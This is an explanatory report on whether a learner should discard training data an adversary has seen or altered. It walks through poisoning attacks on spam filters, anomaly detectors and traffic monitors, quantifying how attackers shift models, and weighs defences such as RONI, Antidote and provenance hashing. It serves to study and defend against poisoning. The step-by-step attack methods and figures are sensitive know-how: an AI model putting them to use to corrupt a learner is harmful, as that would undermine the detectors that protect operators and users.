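# Should a learner discard training data that an adversary has had access to?

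## What it means for training data to be exposed, and what discarding them costs

In machine learning, a program learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. To build a spam filter, for instance, people label thousands of messages as spam or legitimate, and the program works out which features go with each label and uses them to sort new mail. The examples are the training data, and the system that fits a model to them is the learner. Anyone with access to the examples has some influence over the result, so an operator who finds that an intruder has had access must decide whether the examples are still fit to learn from.

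Barreno, Nelson and colleagues argued in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that as an adversary gains more control over the data, the learner's best strategy is to "ignore potentially tainted data", since otherwise the adversary can exploit misplaced trust. They ran no experiment to support this. They included it in a section on defences that they described as speculative, and left it to future research to test how well the techniques work in practice. For theory they pointed to deception games, in which players influence what their opponents get to see. Those games usually assume that every player knows how far the others can manipulate the data. A real operator seldom knows this, which is much of what makes the question difficult.

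### How a learner uses its data

The learner starts with a family of candidate models and a rule for scoring mistakes, which statisticians call a loss. Write x for an example (a message, say) and y for its label (spam or legitimate). The learner looks for the candidate f that makes the total loss over the training set as small as possible:

f* = the f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each training example contributes one term to the sum that training minimizes. An attacker who adds or alters examples can move the minimum and so change the model. An operator who deletes examples can also change it.

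SpamBayes, the spam filter used as a case study in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), works on a simple version of this idea. It splits mail into tokens (roughly, words) and gives each token a spam score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of a new message's tokens and compares the result with two thresholds to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

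A spam filter slowly loses accuracy because spammers change their wording and ordinary correspondents take up new subjects. These changes violate the usual theoretical assumption that future examples come from the same distribution as the training set. Engineers call this data drift and correct for it by refitting the model on recent data, but each refit gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during data collection can make the retrained detector miss a real attack later.

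### Reading, writing and querying

Suppose someone copies the mailbox from which a company's filter learns. This attacker has read access, which means they can see the training data but not change them. The filter works as it did before, but the attacker can now imitate it. *SoK* (2016), a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, explains that someone who has seen the training data can fit a substitute model and test inputs on it in private before sending any to the real system. It calls this the simplest and arguably the weakest attack on the training stage.

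Write access means that the attacker could add, alter or relabel training data. An attacker may not need to break in to get this access to a spam filter's data, because the filter learns from the mail that arrives. Huang and colleagues describe a spammer who sends messages filled with ordinary words, possibly a whole dictionary of them. The victim's system correctly labels these messages as spam, so the spammer doesn't need to falsify any labels. At the next retraining, the spam score of every word in them goes up, and legitimate mail that uses the same words begins to land in the spam folder. If enough of it does, the user is likely to switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements.

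An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see the answers. Anyone with an account behind the filter has this access, since they can send themselves a message and check where it arrives. Even a refusal without an explanation gives the attacker information. Barreno and colleagues observed that an attacker who knows which learning algorithm is running may need only a few well-chosen queries.

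The dictionary mailing is a case of poisoning, which means changing training data so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and crafts an input that a finished model gets wrong, for instance by disguising the words that give an advertisement away or by adding innocent ones. When Huang and colleagues wrote, the known attacks on working spam filters were mostly evasion. Poisoning requires write access, whereas read or query access is directly useful for evasion and can also help a poisoner choose what to write.

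If an operator deletes poisoned examples and retrains the model from scratch, those examples no longer affect it. But deleting examples that an attacker has only read doesn't change the attacker's copy.

Barreno and colleagues found it unclear how much a defender gains by trying to keep training data secret. An attacker usually knows something about the problem beforehand (a spammer knows what ordinary mail looks like), so a defender cannot assume that everything in the training set was secret to begin with. They did grant that an adversary with enough information about the training data could deduce the learner's decision boundary, the line between what it accepts and what it rejects. Their doubt about secrecy concerns data that an attacker has seen, while their advice to ignore tainted data concerns data that an attacker controls, so an operator who discards every leaked file goes further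 than they advised.

### What an operator knows after a breach

In this report, data are suspect if an attacker has had access to them, whether or not anything in them changed, and trusted if the operator has reason, independent of their content, to think the attacker could not have reached them. How much of a dataset is suspect depends heavily on the records the operator kept before the attacker gained access.

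The best-placed operator can identify which individual records have changed. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommend storing a cryptographic hash with each item of raw data, a short code that no longer matches if the item changes. They also recommend digitally signing every revision and keeping a log of changes that can be added to but not erased. Such a log is a form of provenance, the record of where data came from and who could change them, and when. After a breach, the operator can recompute the hashes to see which records differ. But a hash doesn't show whether somebody has read a record, or whether the record was sound when the operator first stored it.

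Sometimes the operator can identify only the period in which its data were exposed. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two incidents at Fireworks AI, which supplies AI infrastructure to other firms. The company discovered one on October 6, 2026. In the other, intruders came through a cloud provider, reached its development machines on October 24, and gained access to datasets and other material. An operator with dates like these can set aside any data added or changed after the intruder arrived. But the intruder may have entered before the day of discovery, so a cautious operator will choose an earlier cutoff.

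The model's behaviour is a poor guide to when an attack began. The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that gradual change in a model's performance suggests ordinary drift, while abrupt change suggests an attack. A slow attack can therefore look like drift, and Barreno and colleagues had already warned that gradual attacks on a continuously trained learner may be difficult to detect.

A firm can also know how much data was exposed without knowing which part. Notion, a workplace software company that uses Fireworks, told its users that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be attributed, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). Nobody has described these conversations as a training set, but a firm that wanted to train on such material would know that few workspaces were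 affected and still be unable to tell whose most of the exposed records were.

In the extreme case, the operator, or anyone downstream, knows only which source was exposed. In August 2026, researchers from the news site Cybernews found an unprotected storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that resells access to many AI models. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, and the company closed it about a month later. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* lists two unanswered questions: how long the storage area had been open, and whether anyone else had copied the files. If a learner had used such a source, all the data from it would be suspect.

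The kind of access an adversary had can be as uncertain as its extent. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, said that the attackers had compromised internal datasets. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public ones and was still investigating whether customer data had been stolen, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker than confirming that every file still matches its hash, and how much weaker depends on how thoroughly the company could look.

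### The possible responses

Discarding all suspect data is the simplest option and requires no assumptions about what the attacker did. It works best when the operator can identify narrowly which data are suspect. Under the NSA guidance, anyone who downloads a web dataset should discard each item that fails its hash check, which removes only the items that changed. If the whole training database fails its certificate check, the advice is to abort the training run and audit the database for modifications. If the operator knows only which source the suspect data came from, discarding them means discarding everything from that source.

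Filtering removes individual examples judged harmful and keeps the rest. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these methods are based on the observation that poisoned examples typically look different from those an attacker does not control. An attacker who knows this has a reason to make the poisoned examples resemble the others.

An operator can also leave the suspect examples in and limit how much any of them can do. One old device is regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated models to the sum that the learner minimises:

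f* = the f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

Here J(f) measures the model's complexity and λ sets how heavily that complexity counts. A large λ makes the learner rely more on its prior assumptions, which reduces an attacker's influence. It also reduces the influence of clean data, so the learner adapts less readily to anything new, a tradeoff that Barreno and colleagues describe. Other methods train several models and have them vote, in the hope that the poisoned data reaches only a minority of them. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single example can change the outcome much, also gives some protection, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that it may lower accuracy.

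If the attacker has tampered with labels, the operator can correct them and keep the examples. Correcting labels does not help against the dictionary mailing, because every label in that attack was already right.

The operator can instead keep the data as they are, perhaps adding clean examples to outnumber the bad ones. The NSA guidance endorses adding clean examples if few of the existing ones are poisoned, but notes that this works only during training, so it doesn't help a model that has already learned from the poison. Keeping the data is an easy choice if the attacker had read-only access, but a much harder one otherwise.

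### The price of throwing data away

Take the simplest thing a learner might estimate, a proportion: the share of messages containing a certain phrase that turn out to be spam. If the true share is p and the learner has n independent examples, the estimate will fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the truth 95% of the time. For p near one half and 10,000 examples this comes to 0.98 percentage points. Throw half of the examples away and it rises to 1.39 points. Half of the data have gone and the margin has widened by about four tenths of a point, because the error shrinks only with the square root of n. An operator with plenty of data and a real fear of poisoning might well pay that. Keeping the data has a price too, and it grows with the share that the attacker controls, up to limits that learning theorists have worked out.

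However, this calculation understates the loss from discarding data, because it is valid only if the discarded half resembles the half that remains. Suspect data are seldom a random sample. They come from one month, one supplier or one group of users. An operator who drops October's mail also loses whatever was new in October, and more mail from September can't replace it.

Discarding data hurts rare groups most. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 messages are in a minority language and that 80 of those are in the suspect half. Discarding that half widens the margin of error for a proportion estimated within the group from 9.8 points to about 22. Overall accuracy would barely change. If the group accounts for 1% of incoming mail, a filter that got every one of its messages wrong would lose at most one point of overall accuracy. Papernot and colleagues argue more generally that the standard guarantee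 in learning theory covers only the expected loss, which is an average. A model can therefore score well on its test while being far off in regions where examples are scarce, and an adversary may exploit those regions.

Having less honest data also makes the next attack easier. Huang and colleagues noted that rare words are the most vulnerable part of a spam filter, because their scores depend on so few messages that a few attack emails can shift them quickly. Rare words are also less likely to appear in future mail, which limits what an attacker gains from any one of them. Deleting honest messages makes more words rare. It also increases the share of the training set that is malicious. A hundred malicious messages make up about 1% of the set when they join 10,000 honest ones, and about 2% when they join 5,000. Similarly, in a small model of an attacker shifting a detector, Barreno and colleagues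 found that the effort required grows with the number of honest points already in place.

One open problem listed at the end of their paper is whether game theory can suggest a strategy for secure retraining. The question is fair because an attacker can exploit any fixed rule, including the rule of always discarding exposed data. An intruder who knows that the operator deletes every file an intruder has touched can get the most valuable files deleted just by opening them and leaving clear traces.

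## An intrusion detector that retrains on its own traffic

Many learners train on a sliding window, in which each new example replaces an old one, so the training set stays the same size and follows recent conditions. These learners discard data whether or not anybody has attacked them. Every malicious example eventually drops out of the window, but so do the clean examples, and losing those helps an attacker. Researchers have calculated how much it helps for one simple kind of network intrusion detector.

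### A sphere around normal traffic

The detector turns each item of traffic, such as a request to a web server, into a list of numbers. The list fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. The detector averages the n points in its training set,

c = (1/n) Σ xⱼ

and accepts a new point x as normal if it lies within a fixed distance r of that mean:

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The accepted region is therefore a sphere of radius r centred on c, and anything outside it raises an alarm. To keep up with changing traffic, the detector recalculates the mean after every point it accepts. It learns nothing from the points it rejects, and the radius stays at the value the operator set.

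The idea of attacking such a detector through its retraining came from work on virus and intrusion detection at Berkeley. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the first analyses to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006, who assumed that the detector keeps all the data it has ever accepted. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, extended the analysis to sliding windows. They admit that the detector is extremely simple, but it was popular in computer security because it needs so little computation.

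The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular malicious request, the target, which currently lies outside the sphere. They know how the detector works and have read access to all its training data, but their write access only lets them add points, not alter or delete them. This attacker is plausible for a public web server, since anyone can send it requests, and someone who listens in on its traffic sees roughly what the detector has learned from.

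Because the detector ignores whatever it rejects, the attacker has to send points that fall inside the sphere. Each one pulls the mean slightly towards itself. Write a for the direction from the original mean to the target, as an arrow of length 1. A new point x moves the mean towards the target in proportion to (x − c)·a, which is the part of the step from c to x that runs in the direction of the target. No accepted point is further than r from c, so this part can be at most r. It equals r only when

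x = c + ra

This point is on the line towards the target, at the edge of the accepted region. After the detector learns from it, the sphere moves a little, and the attacker places the next point at the new edge. If the attacker keeps doing this, the target eventually falls inside the sphere.

### What old data are worth

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by D, the distance in radii that the mean has moved towards the target. A target 5 radii beyond the edge of the sphere requires D = 5.

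Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and keeps everything, and that from now on every new point comes from the attacker. The k-th attack point is one of n + k points in the average, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). Solving for i gives the least number of points the attacker needs:

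i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

This number grows exponentially with the distance to the target.

Now fix the size of the training set at n. In the version that is easiest to analyse, which Kloft and Laskov call average-out, the detector makes room for a new point by subtracting one copy of the current mean, so that c becomes c + (x − c)/n. Each attack point then moves the mean by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it. After i points,

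D = i/n

and the attacker needs only nD points. For a detector with n = 1,000, the two formulas give:

| Displacement needed (radii) | Attack points if all data are kept | Attack points with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

For the target 5 radii away, the window cuts the attacker's work by a factor of almost 30.

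The difference comes from the old clean points, which hold the mean in place. In both cases the target comes within reach when the original data's share of the average has fallen to about e^(−5), or 0.7%. If the detector keeps everything, the attacker can lower that share only by adding points, and needs 147,400 of them. With the window, the share shrinks by a thousandth every time a new point arrives, because the window removes clean data that the attacker has no means of deleting.

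The attacker's own points also become a weight if the detector keeps them. Barreno and colleagues showed this for a detector that retrains in rounds instead of after every point. Sending everything in one round is a poor plan, because every point has to fit inside the sphere as it stood before the round began. Points sent early also make the sphere harder to move later. For a displacement of D over T retrainings, with no clean data in the way at all, they found that the attacker needs at least

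((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1)

points. With D = 5 this comes to about 198 points over 10 retrainings, and it falls towards 55 as retraining becomes more frequent. The displacement can also never exceed T radii. So an operator who keeps all the data can slow this attack simply by retraining less often, though the detector will then take longer to pick up honest changes too.

### Choosing which point to drop

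Average-out makes proofs easier and only requires the detector to store the mean. Other rules remove an actual point from the training set. Random-out removes one chosen at random. On average, the removed point equals the mean, so the expected displacement is again i/n.

Most people would understand a sliding window to mean oldest-out, which removes the point with the earliest timestamp. In a 2010 preprint of their longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent to average-out, because the attacker's moves don't affect which point leaves under either rule. That is enough to show that oldest-out is no safer, and following the average step by step shows that it is worse. While the clean points are leaving, each exchange removes a point that was on average at the original mean and adds one a full radius ahead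 of the current mean. The gain per attack point is therefore (1 + D)/n instead of 1/n. After n attack points, the clean data have gone and D has reached about e − 1, or 1.72, compared with 1 under average-out. From then on the mean advances by roughly 2/n per point, because the points that leave are old attack points well behind it. Reaching the target 5 radii away takes about 2,670 attack points, compared with 5,000 under average-out.

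A cleverer rule, nearest-out, removes the stored point most similar to the new one. Kloft and Laskov found that this does not protect the varied old data from an attacker who sends a stream of similar points, although they had expected those points mostly to replace one another. For each stored point, the attacker works out the region in which a new point would have that stored point as its nearest neighbour. They then choose the position, across all these regions, that would put the new point furthest ahead of the one it replaces in the direction of the target. This is usually a corner of a region.

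They had no formula for the result, so they simulated it. They drew 100 starting points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions and ran 500 attack steps. The displacement always grew linearly, and it grew faster in more dimensions. With few dimensions, the attacker did about as badly as against a detector that keeps everything. With 100 dimensions, the attacker did better than against average-out, because the region around each stored point is large in a high-dimensional space, so a new point can land far from its nearest neighbour and still replace it. The rate of displacement stops increasing once the number of dimensions exceeds the number of training points.

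The rule does hinder the attacker somewhat. If the sphere moves so far that it no longer overlaps a clean point's region, nothing the detector accepts can replace that point, so it stays in the training set permanently and slows the attack. The attacker has to watch for points at risk of this and replace them while it's still possible.

### When honest traffic keeps arriving

So far the attacker has supplied every new point, which is far too pessimistic for a busy server. Suppose instead that a new point comes from the attacker with probability v and from an honest user otherwise. For the average-out detector, an attack point moves the mean forward by 1/n of a radius, and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected displacement therefore follows

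E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + [v − (1 − v)E(Dᵢ)]/n

The forward and backward terms balance at

D = v/(1 − v)

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, no matter how long the attack goes on. At equilibrium a share v of the data lies one radius ahead of the mean and the rest sits around the original centre, and v/(1 − v) is the only position of the mean consistent with that. An attacker who supplies 20% of new points can move the sphere by a quarter of a radius on average. At 50% the limit is one full radius. The variance of the displacement also goes to zero for a large window and a long attack, so a lucky run is unlikely to carry the attacker much further.

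Kloft and Laskov describe this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for a detector that keeps all its data. But the comparison makes the window look better than it is, because the exponential bound is for an attacker who supplies all the new points. If the detector that keeps all its data faces the same 20% attacker, the same balancing argument gives the same ceiling of 0.25. The protection therefore comes from the honest traffic that keeps arriving, and discarding old data adds nothing to it. Keeping all the data only slows the approach to the ceiling. With n = 1,000, the windowed detector reaches nine tenths of the ceiling after about 2,900 new points, honest and malicious together, and the detector that keeps everything reaches it after about 16,800.

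The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The detector starts from clean data, and its radius is fixed.
- The attacker's share stays at v, with each point's origin independent of the others.
- Honest points come independently from one unchanging distribution, centred on the original mean and contained in the original sphere.
- The detector accepts every honest point, however far the sphere has moved.

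The last assumption is clearly false for this detector. As the sphere moves, some honest points fall outside it, the detector rejects them, and the attacker's share of what it learns from goes up. The sphere then moves faster and rejects more honest points. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, therefore added a safeguard. The operator watches the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest traffic that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator reloads an earlier, safe version of the detector. The ceiling on expected displacement then becomes

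(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

provided that honest traffic is spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack. For v = 20% and α = 0.5% this is 0.256, hardly more than before.

Reloading a safe version is a way of discarding suspect data, since it throws out everything the detector has learned since that version, whether from honest or malicious traffic. The operator reloads only when false alarms rise, but they also rise when users start sending a new kind of request, and in that case going back to an older detector produces even more of them. The operator also needs some way to tell which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data for a period, such as 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate with confidence.

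### Tests on real web traffic

For their experiments, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. From 145,069 requests they sampled 2,950. They also used 69 attack instances from 20 real exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, which gives a space of 256³, or nearly 17 million, dimensions. About 250 directions in that space were enough to capture 99% of the variation among the requests.

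An attack that works in theory may be hard to turn into real requests, because most points in the detector's feature space do not correspond to any valid sequence of bytes. Kloft and Laskov got around this by splicing together pieces of recorded requests to approximate the point they wanted. They could hide the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. The spliced requests tended to be long, which might give an attacker away.

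In another experiment, the attacker supplied all the new traffic to a nearest-out detector with 250 training points. The displacement again grew linearly, at about half the average-out rate because of the approximations. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker had overwritten between 2% and 35% of the initial number of points.

Those numbers are low because the exploits were close to the sphere. The nearest was 0.058 radii beyond the edge and the furthest 0.179. At such short distances the exponential and the straight line hardly differ. As the top row of the table above shows, keeping all the data would have raised the number of points the attacker needed from 180 to about 197. The factor of 30 applies only to a target much further away than any exploit in this collection. Old clean data would therefore have been a poor defence against the exploits tested, which weakens the case against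 discarding it.

Limiting the attacker's share of traffic protects better at these distances. The smallest share v with which the attack can succeed is the one that makes v/(1 − v) equal to the exploit's distance. For the 20 exploits, this critical share ranged from 5.5% for the nearest to 15.2% for the furthest. Simulations with the average-out detector agreed closely. For the nearest exploit, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 4.5% of the points and succeeded at 6%. For the furthest, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. An attacker with 20% of the traffic could have reached every exploit in the set.

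How hard it is for an attacker to supply 5% or 15% of the traffic depends on the site. It may be impractical on a busy one, as Kloft and Laskov suggest, but a single compromised machine could presumably supply that much on a quiet internal server. The evidence also comes from only one web server over ten days, and the detector was simple even for its time.

### Why operators forget anyway

Even if a window makes poisoning easier, Kloft and Laskov consider it impractical to keep all the data. They argue that network traffic changes with the time of day and the software people run, so a detector that never discards old data will fail to keep up with those changes.

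Suppose that normal traffic drifts steadily by one radius every 10,000 points. The points in an oldest-out window of 1,000 are on average 500 points old, so their mean trails current traffic by 0.05 of a radius. If a detector has instead kept all of the last 20,000 points, its mean trails by 10,000 points, or one radius, even if it accepted everything along the way. The centre of current normal traffic is then on the edge of the detector's sphere, so it rejects much of what honest users send. Because it doesn't learn from the points it rejects, catching up is hard.

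Kloft and Laskov offer a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles the number of points an attacker needs to reach a given target, but it also doubles the detector's lag behind legitimate changes in traffic.

An operator with some trusted data can also give that data a permanent share w of the average and let new traffic update only the rest. By the same balancing argument as before, even an attacker who supplies all the new traffic then cannot push the mean beyond (1 − w)/w radii. With w = 80%, the limit is a quarter of a radius, but the mean also follows only 20% of any honest drift. Because a slow attack can look like drift, any defense that limits how far the attack moves the mean also limits how well the mean tracks honest changes in traffic.

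The right balance depends on how fast real traffic drifts, which the experiments cannot show. Kloft and Laskov drew their legitimate requests at random from a fixed pool, and their proofs assume an unchanging distribution. They measured the harm forgetting does under attack, but not its benefit when nobody is attacking.

### A detector that starts afresh every week

Huang and colleagues describe experiments on a detector that monitors traffic volumes on Abilene, a research network that spanned the United States. It looks for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a destination with traffic. Each week the operator discards older data and retrains the detector on the previous week's measurements, after removing everything that the current detector flagged as anomalous.

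This detector uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions along which measurements vary most. Traffic volumes on different network links tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most normal traffic. The detector raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them.

An attacker who plans to flood a certain route can prepare by sending extra traffic, which Huang and colleagues call chaff, along it while the detector is collecting training data. The chaff makes the volume on that route vary more. Because the detector's method finds directions of high variation, it begins to treat large swings on the route as normal, and the later flood stands out less.

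How well this works depends on what the attacker can see. Huang and colleagues compared an attacker who adds chaff at random, one who sees the traffic volume on the link where they inject it, and one who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. They included the third, which is impossible in practice, to show the limits of the attack. The second, the realistic case, raised the average traffic on the links by 10% during one week of training, which increased the share of floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

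A 10% jump in a week might attract attention, so in a slower version of the attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. Huang and colleagues named this version Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water, and tested weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 15% a week, chaff quadruples in ten weeks, whereas at 1% it takes more than two and a half years. At 5% and 15%, the detector was missing significantly more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

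The weekly cleaning fails because the detector that does it has learned from the attacker's data. In the first week it lets a little chaff through. Each new detector learns from the chaff the previous one missed and lets slightly more through. Because old data is discarded each week, no traffic from before the attack is left in the training set to expose the change by the time the chaff is large.

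Cleaning the data with several older models does not necessarily solve this. Kloft and Laskov discuss a 2009 method by Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues that keeps small models built on earlier stretches of data and uses them to screen the data for the newest one. An attacker who knows those models can look for points that all of them accept and use these to poison the new model. Another approach, which researchers have tried on spam filters, is to test how each example affects the learner's accuracy before admitting it.

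The operator can also keep the suspect week and make the learner less sensitive to it. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, evaluated a detector called Antidote, which finds principal directions using a method less influenced by extreme measurements and sets its alarm threshold differently. On clean data, it performed about as well as the original detector. With 10% chaff, the original became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while Antidote became only slightly worse. In this case, the operator could have limited the attacker's influence without deciding which measurements to throw away.

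## A spam filter that tests each message before learning from it

Nelson also tested the opposite of Antidote's approach on the spam filter SpamBayes. In this approach, the operator decides message by message what the filter may learn from. The main threat to the filter was a mailing full of ordinary words, which he calls a dictionary attack.

### How a word gets its score

SpamBayes scores a token by the number of messages that contain it, so repeating a word within a message makes no difference. If a token appears in n_s of the N_s spam messages and in n_h of the N_h legitimate ones, its raw score is

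P = (n_s/N_s) / (n_s/N_s + n_h/N_h)

A word seen once, in a single spam message, would get the maximum score of 1 on this formula. To avoid such hasty judgements, SpamBayes pulls the score towards 0.5, and pulls harder the fewer messages it has seen. With n = n_s + n_h, the default settings give

q = (0.5 + nP) / (1 + n)

To classify a new message, SpamBayes ignores tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and selects up to 150 of the others, taking those furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores in a statistical test to give the message a score between 0 and 1. Messages scoring up to 0.15 are labeled legitimate, those above 0.9 spam, and those in between unsure.

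Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "plumbing" appears in five of the legitimate ones and in no spam. The word's score is 0.08, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate. The filter then learns from 101 attack messages that contain the word, all correctly labelled as spam, and the score jumps to 0.95. The score of a much more common word, which appears in half of the legitimate mail and a fifth of the spam, rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack therefore works through the less common words, as Huang and colleagues noted, and an ordinary message usually contains some of them.

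SpamBayes scores each token separately, so adding a token to an attack message doesn't weaken the message's effect on the others. Nelson concludes that, apart from some extreme cases, an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible token.

### What the attacker has to know

For his experiments, Nelson drew on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around the mail of the energy company Enron. He trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of them, half of them spam, and then added attack messages. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always learned the attack messages as spam. With 101 of them, about 1% of the training set, the results were:

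| What each attack message contains | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |
| The 25,000 commonest words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups | 19% |
| The 90,000 commonest words on Usenet | 37% |
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |

The dictionary represents an attacker who knows only which language the victim uses, while the Usenet lists represent one who also knows how people write, including slang and misspellings. The longer Usenet list did twice as much damage as the dictionary with slightly fewer words, because about 26,600 of its words occur somewhere in the email collection, compared with 16,100 from the dictionary.

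The simulated attack is impossible to send, but it shows how much an attacker could still gain from better knowledge. General word lists lack the names, addresses and jargon of a particular office, which someone with read access to the mailbox could copy. Nelson didn't test an attacker who uses the victim's own vocabulary, but the damage would presumably fall between 37% and 96%, because new mail always contains some new tokens.

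These attacks are larger than the figure of 1% suggests. When the attacker supplies 2% of the messages, the dictionary version contains seven times as many tokens as all the clean training mail. An operator could refuse to learn from very long messages, since fewer than 1% of the legitimate ones exceed 5,000 tokens. As Nelson points out, the attacker can split the dictionary across several messages, but the attack then needs many more of them. Each copy of the dictionary would take 20 messages of 5,000 words, so delivering every word 101 times would take about 2,020 messages, or 17% of the training set. The shorter Usenet list would need only 505.

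An attacker may also know something about a particular message the victim will receive. In Nelson's example, a company wants a rival's bid to end up in the spam folder, so it sends the victim spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. The messages in this focused attack can be of normal length. When they contained half of the target message's tokens and there were 101 of them among 10,000 messages, the filter labelled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

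Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) had found a much weaker effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Adding 100 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 diverted only 32% of the targets. The attacker in that experiment guessed each word with a probability of one half, so the share of words known varied from message to message. The dissertation fixed that share and used only targets with more than 100 tokens, so short messages may be harder to block than the 90% figure suggests.

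Reading old mail helps an attacker predict the words of a future message to the extent that people repeat themselves. Companies, for example, write bids from templates and sign them with the same names. In another experiment, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and 1% contamination, an attacker who knew 30% of the target's tokens diverted 70% of the targets, and one who knew 10% diverted 22%.

### Reject On Negative Impact

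Since the labels are correct in both attacks, the operator has to ask separately whether the filter should learn from a message. Nelson's method for deciding this is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It needs a stock of trusted mail, about 1,000 messages in his main test, and works as follows:

1. The operator sets aside 25 spam and 25 legitimate messages for calibration.
2. From the other 950, the operator draws 100 messages to train on and another 100 as a quiz, and repeats the draw to get three such pairs.
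3. For each pair, the operator trains one filter on the 100 training messages and another on the same 100 plus the candidate, and then compares how many spam and how many legitimate quiz messages each gets right.
4. The operator averages the changes over the three pairs, and puts the calibration messages through the same procedure to see how much an ordinary message shifts the results.
5. If the candidate lowers either count by more than the calibration messages typically do, the operator discards it. The limit is three standard deviations below their median.

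The small training sets make the test sensitive, since one message among 100 can change word scores far more than one among 10,000.

When the 2008 paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list, one member suggested implementing RONI to defend against the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he was probably already doing something similar, "just intuitively", when he trained his filter by hand.

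RONI caught every dictionary message in Nelson's test, whichever word list the attacker used. Each one shifted the error rates by more than five standard deviations from the median. The first trial was smaller, with five draws of 20 training and 50 validation messages. In that trial, training on any dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups without error.

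That gap didn't appear in the larger test, which also included legitimate candidates and used a calibrated threshold. RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of the ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. Most mail is not part of an attack, so even at these low rates the operator can discard more ordinary messages than attack messages. In a week without an attack, all the discarded messages are ordinary. If 10 of 1,000 new messages are dictionary messages, the operator discards those 10 along with about 29 ordinary ones.

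Without an attack, the false rejections lowered the share of legitimate mail the filter classified correctly from about 97.5% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%. Nelson suggests that training on some ordinary messages hurts the filter more than it helps.

### Harm that the quiz doesn't measure

RONI did much worse against the focused attack. The table shows the share of targets that the filter still labelled legitimate after an attack with 1% contamination:

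| Target's tokens known to the attacker | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A dictionary message raises the scores of so many words that the filter is bound to misclassify some of the quiz messages, whereas a focused message raises the scores of words in one future email, and the quiz set may contain no similar email. RONI rejected only 7% of the focused messages when the attacker knew 10% of the tokens and 25% when the attacker knew all of them, probably because a longer list of words overlaps more with other mail. Knowing more tokens therefore makes the attack stronger but also slightly easier to detect. Even at its best, RONI protected only about a fifth of the targets.

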